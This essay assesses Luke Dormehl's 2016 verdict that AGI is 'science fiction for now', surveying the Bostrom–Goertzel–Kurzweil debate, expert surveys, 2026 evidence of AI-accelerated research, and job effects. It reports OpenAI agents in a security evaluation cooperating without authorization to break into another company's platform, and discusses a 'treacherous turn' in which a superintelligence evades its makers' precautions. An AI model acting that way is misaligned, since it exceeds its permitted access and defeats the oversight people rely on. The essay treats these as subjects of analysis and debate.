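Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His headline made the further claim that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

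Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, and that a distant date does not show the risk is small. An expert could answer "more than 25 years" and still expect a disaster. The two surveys hardly conflict on dates either. The median view in Müller and Bostrom's survey was that human-level machines were as likely as not by 2040, with superintelligence some years later. Someone who shared that view would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016.

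The quarter who answered "never" did disagree with Bostrom, but Etzioni did not ask for their reasons. Robert Logan and Adriana Braga (2020) gave some of their own in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. They argued that human intelligence also includes curiosity, imagination, values and humour, and that AI will never entirely replace it. They cited a case in astronomy in which an automated program rejected one detector's record of two neutron stars merging because of a glitch in the data, and a scientist recovered the signal by checking the records himself. The case is good evidence against trusting that program alone, but one failure cannot show what all future programs will be unable to do.

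Bostrom's case does not depend on most experts expecting AGI soon. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build AGI, summarised the argument in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). If human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence to disaster unless people met very particular conditions, even a 1 percent chance that it is near deserves attention. Six of Etzioni's eighty fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years. But the argument depends heavily on its second step, and a reader who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to lead to disaster will find the 1 percent much less alarming.

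In a newer AAAI survey, more than three-quarters of respondents said that the methods behind today's systems were unlikely to lead to AGI, according to a 2025 press report posted on Slashdot. This supports Marcus more than Etzioni, since a researcher who doubts current methods may still expect better ones soon.

### Objections to the argument itself

Some critics thought the fears relied too heavily on the word "intelligence." Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, called it a "suitcase word," Marvin Minsky's term for a word with many different meanings packed into it. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence objected in 2016 that intelligence is always skill at some task, and that skills can trade off. People think far faster than they can speak, so they have to guess at what others leave unsaid. If emotional intelligence grew out of that limit, a machine without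 it might never match people's emotional intelligence, and so might never surpass them at everything.

Lawrence also argued that prediction has limits. As in weather forecasting, small errors grow over time until extra computing power barely helps. A sensible machine would account for this and often hold off from acting. One of Bostrom's machines, given a target of a million paperclips, keeps making more after reaching it in case it has miscounted. Lawrence thought this was stupid because the extra effort gains almost nothing.

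Neither point removes the danger. Goertzel credits the philosopher David Chalmers with showing that a vague concept of intelligence is no obstacle to an intelligence explosion, as long as some important abilities can keep improving. A machine that is bad at sympathy but very good at engineering and strategy might still be dangerous. It would only need to predict events better than the people trying to stop it, not foresee the distant future. Lawrence's point about surplus paperclips assumes that wasted effort counts against the machine's goal. Whether a real machine would stop making them depends on whether its designers gave it a reason to avoid waste.

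Goertzel's own criticism is more damaging, partly because he agreed with Bostrom on so much. He expected human-level AGI within one or two decades and superintelligence within years of that. He also agreed that a machine free to rewrite itself would probably drift away from its original goals. But he did not think this would probably kill everyone. He objected that Bostrom kept showing that a catastrophe was possible and then writing as though it were likely. In his eighth chapter, for example, Bostrom asks "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought he argued there only that doom was plausible.

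Goertzel's main example is the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns only which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. He replied that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody plans for that. He argued that the minds people will actually build are what matters. A mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to humanity, but engineers will build particular systems, teach them and work alongside them, and this will shape the systems' goals. He made a similar complaint about instrumental convergence, the claim that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek survival and resources, because the phrase could mean 90 percent of the agents people might build or 0.01 percent.

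Torres replies to the point about teaching that human values are complicated, and that getting most of them right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90 percent similar to the right person. This would explain how careful designers could still produce a dangerous machine. But values may not work like phone numbers. Most people manage to live alongside neighbours whose values differ a good deal from their own, although none of them is vastly more powerful than all the rest.

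Goertzel is right that Bostrom gives no good estimate of how likely disaster is, though Goertzel has none either. He suggests that researchers could make progress by experimenting on weaker systems instead of debating whether a machine would behave well only until it was strong enough to rebel. They could then see under what conditions the weaker systems do something similar.

### Kurzweil and the double-edged sword

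Kurzweil accepted the part of Bostrom's case that Ng and Brooks rejected, since he expected machines to overtake people within his own lifetime or soon after. In a December 2014 essay for *Time*, he granted that AI might become an existential threat but added, in a line Warwick quotes, "it won't be the first one". He recalled sitting under his school desk during civil defence drills in the 1950s, and said people had since lived with the possibility that a terrorist would engineer a virus to which nobody was immune. He wrote that technology had always been a double-edged sword, beginning with fire, which warmed people but also burned down their villages.

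His model for handling the danger was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering. He noted that there had been no serious accident in the field in the four decades that followed. He did not claim that the danger was imaginary, and Torres lists him among those who have voiced serious concern about superintelligence.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because if people had not survived, nobody would be here to consider the question. Second, the earlier dangers could not plan. A warhead cannot resist being dismantled, and a virus cannot pretend to be harmless so that its makers will release it. The Asilomar rules worked on organisms that could not deliberately evade them. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a superintelligence would know its makers' precautions and look for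 ways around them. Kurzweil's best answer is that people will have many weaker systems to learn from first, but that requires a gradual transition.

Kurzweil has changed his forecast less than almost anyone else in the debate. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept his old dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. The first, 2029, is now three years away.

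## Dormehl's own judgment, and how it has held up

Kurzweil praised *Thinking Machines*, but Dormehl's view of AGI is closer to Ng's. In the passage that Mal Warwick on Books quotes, Dormehl calls speculation about where AGI might take people "interesting, but ultimately the stuff of science fiction for now". He does not call AGI impossible or safe in that passage. Warwick, not Dormehl, adds that it makes more sense to think about finding work for the people AI displaces.

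Dormehl gave some of his reasons in a 2016 interview with Cocking for Irish Tech News. Kurzweil had predicted in a 2005 book that the Singularity would come in 2045, but Cocking thought he had moved it there from about 2025, and asked whether it might slip again. Dormehl replied that, depending on the definition, he did not expect it by either date, though he expected astonishing advances in the meantime. He distrusted two supposed short cuts: building an artificial neural network as large as the brain, and matching human performance in many separate skills, such as recognising faces, then stitching the results together. He did not say what else a mind would need.

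He also doubted that the Singularity would be singular and suggested "a Plurality" instead, without explaining the word. He may have meant that machines will surpass people in different skills at different times, or that there will be many important systems rather than one. If he meant many systems, he was disagreeing with Bostrom, who feared a single machine with no serious rivals. A plurality would not necessarily be safer. Several machines of similar power might keep one another in check, but their makers might compete too hard to slow down for safety.

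When Cocking asked whether he was hopeful, Dormehl said he avoided "techno-determinism", the idea that technology drives history and people are powerless. He said researchers have many different goals, and the deployment of AI "will depend on us". He thought it more important to ask whether people wanted AI to augment or replace them. He said the overwhelming majority of researchers wanted it to extend lives, make people more creative and provide better jobs, and he agreed.

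This is a sensible answer to fatalism about ordinary software, but for superintelligence it depends on people having already solved the control problem. The owners of Bostrom's paperclip machine have harmless intentions but still lose control of it.

### How reviewers read the book

The publicity gave little hint of this verdict. The publisher's summary, reprinted by the library service LibraryAware, describes a "possibly terrifying" future that is "much closer than many would imagine". Eric Albright, who reviewed the audiobook for *Library Journal*, called Dormehl "definitely an optimist" but said he also warned of problems. The Kirkus reviewer thought the book made a convincing and "often disturbing" case that people were in for a wild ride. According to getAbstract, Dormehl "speculates with relish" about where AI might lead, including a Singularity that ends human intellectual dominance.

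The reviewer for The Spectator Australia recommended the book to anyone who wanted to know about "our robotic soon-to-be overlords". The phrase was a joke, and Penguin's author page, *Luke Dormehl*, uses it as praise. But the same review ends by suggesting that machines may start to take the lead "surprisingly soon". None of these descriptions contradicts Dormehl's verdict, since a writer can enjoy speculating about something he regards as science fiction, but they do suggest that a reader could finish the book without noticing that verdict.

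Kurzweil had a stake in the subject beyond his own forecasts. Minsky had been his mentor for 54 years, and Kurzweil believed that merging with superintelligent AIs was people's best strategy. In his review, he wrote that Dormehl "shares my optimism" about using AI as "brain extenders" to keep up with economic change. Dormehl had told Cocking the year before that he did not expect the Singularity by 2045, but Kurzweil did not mention this. The review is good evidence that Dormehl was optimistic about jobs, but not that he shared Kurzweil's timetable.

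### What "for now" leaves open

"For now" is a claim about timing. As Dafoe and Russell wrote in reply to Etzioni, a distant date does not show that the risk is small. Whether people can wait also depends on how long it would take to make the machine safe.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040. If safety research needs twenty years, it would have to begin by 2020, four years after Dormehl's book came out, to be finished by then. Starting in 2020 would still leave an even chance of finishing too late, so anyone who wanted better odds would have to plan for an earlier arrival.

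| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Median year in the survey | Latest start for twenty years of research | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2002 | 14 years earlier |
| 50% | 2040 | 2020 | 4 years later |
| 90% | 2075 | 2055 | 39 years later |

To have a 90 percent chance of finishing in time, researchers would have had to start by 2002. The real deadline could be somewhat later, since the survey dates are for human-level machines and superintelligence might take longer. The twenty years of research is also an invented figure. For an even chance, researchers would have to start by 2030 if the work took ten years, and by 2000 if it took forty. Nobody in 2016 knew how long the control problem would take to solve, which was a reason to begin early, because people would find out how hard it was only by working on it.

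Ng's objection still applies, though. Researchers who start too early may study the wrong kind of machine. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* points out that the key paper behind systems like ChatGPT appeared only in 2017, after Dormehl had finished writing. A programme begun in 2016 would have had to change direction almost at once. Some of its work might have remained useful, such as research on how to state a goal so that a machine cannot satisfy it in an unwanted way.

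### The best defence of Dormehl

People had heard confident forecasts many times before, including Simon's. Booklist's reviewer recalls that the scientists at the first AI conference, in 1956, thought they needed only a summer to prove the worth of independently thinking computers. *Ways to think about AGI* describes a wave of excitement every few decades since 1946. The Spectator's reviewer tells of a researcher in the 1970s whose subordinate scolded him for predicting how soon robots would pick up people's socks. The researcher replied that all his dates fell after his retirement. Given this record, Dormehl had good reason in 2016 to discount anyone's date for AGI, and he was right that no such machine existed.

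Meanwhile, AI was already causing problems that people could address. Discussing a fatal crash involving a Tesla, Dormehl told Cocking that AI's ethical and legal aspects had often been "woefully ignored". He thought the crash called for investigation, even though he expected self-driving cars to become safer than human drivers. A legislator in 2016 could write rules for such cars, but would have struggled to write useful ones for a superintelligence.

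Many researchers still take this side. The University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* describes academics who think the risk of an AI apocalypse is small compared with the harm AI may be doing now. In NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction. He is more worried about a society that leaves so much of its thinking to AI that there is "very little room for human excellence". In The Conversation, experts disagreed about whether AI is an existential threat. One wanted oversight and responsible development instead of speculation about superintelligence. Another, Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University, thought the threat was real because leading models were quickly gaining general-purpose abilities.

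The defence justifies giving AGI little space in a short popular book. It does less to justify calling the subject science fiction, which implies that nobody needs to prepare for it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* more carefully argues that companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, but that they will eventually have to face the risk if they want to build AGI. Dormehl could have said this without giving up his doubts about dates.

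### General ability

Dormehl doubted that combining separate skills would produce a mind. Researchers have since begun testing AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, on whole jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a score of 41.3 percent for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its previous model, Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

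A more than sixteenfold increase in thirteen months makes it hard to leave general ability to science fiction. A program that can do two-fifths of such a varied set of jobs is no longer narrow in the way that a chess computer or Google Translate was in 2016. But it still fails on almost three-fifths of them, and a freelance project is easier to hand to a machine than most salaried jobs, because the client has already decided what to ask for and the work ends when the file arrives. The index does not test whether an agent could manage colleagues or learn a job over several months. It also provides no evidence about safety, since an agent that scored 100 percent could be obedient or could be waiting for a chance to disobey.

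### The pace of AI research

The Singularity that Dormehl doubted depends on machines speeding up the design of better machines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that this has begun. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

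Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. But the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

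Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This need not contradict METR, since the two companies may use AI differently and they measured progress differently. DeepMind's result does show that a company can hand over most of its programming without getting much faster, perhaps because other work, such as deciding what to try next, limits its progress. DeepMind's position became less clear in late November, when one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini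 releases*.

Even METR's figure describes a faster pace, not yet an explosion. If Anthropic's pace stayed at double the old rate, the nineteen years from now to 2045 would bring 38 years of progress at the old rate. If the pace kept doubling every year, the same progress would take less than four years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, calculating that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report similarly. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. But not having seen them is weaker than evidence that none will appear, and a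 single doubling cannot show whether the next one will come sooner or later.

Dormehl was right that there would be no Singularity by 2025, and he may yet be right about 2045. His confidence now looks less justified, because companies are trying to measure the process that would prove him wrong. How dangerous that process is remains a separate question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for faster research.

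### Whether deployment depends on people

In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had cooperated in unauthorized ways and broken into another company's platform. People chose to run those agents, as Dormehl said they would, but this did not give them control over what the agents did next. The incident does not show that the agents had lasting aims of their own or wanted power over anyone.

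It does weaken one argument for dismissing Bostrom. The argument, made in the 2024 Quillette essay, is that humans have to put goals into software and that nothing in a program is equivalent to desire. That may be true, but agents given a goal and some freedom in how to reach it can cause trouble without desiring anything. Bostrom's paperclip machine also gets its goal from people.

### Jobs

Dormehl claimed that AI would be a net positive for employment, but he allowed for a great deal of disruption. According to Booklist's reviewer, he warned that AI might soon displace half of the workers in technologically advanced countries, in offices as well as factories. Both the claim and the warning can be true if enough of the displaced workers find other work, as earlier generations did when they left the farms. Kurzweil notes in support that the average American job pays eleven times as much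 per hour, after inflation, as it did a century ago.

So far the effect on employment looks small. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above their usual trend.

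Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a net gain, because the first adds up job losses over three and a half years, while the second compares the current number of jobs with a trend. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count of losses leaves out people they never hired. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to take one. The figures are compatible with Dormehl's optimism, but they cover too short a period to confirm it.

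His optimism about jobs also depends on his verdict about AGI. Displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors could not do the work there. That history would no longer be a good guide if AGI arrived, because an AGI could do most of the new office jobs that its arrival created. People might keep some of those jobs because customers prefer a human or the law requires one, and physical work might last longer.

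### Dormehl since 2016

Dormehl has continued to write about AI. His later biography in Worth describes him as focused on its "potential benefits and risks" and its possible impact on humanity. This doesn't show how serious he now thinks the risks are, or whether he would still call AGI science fiction.
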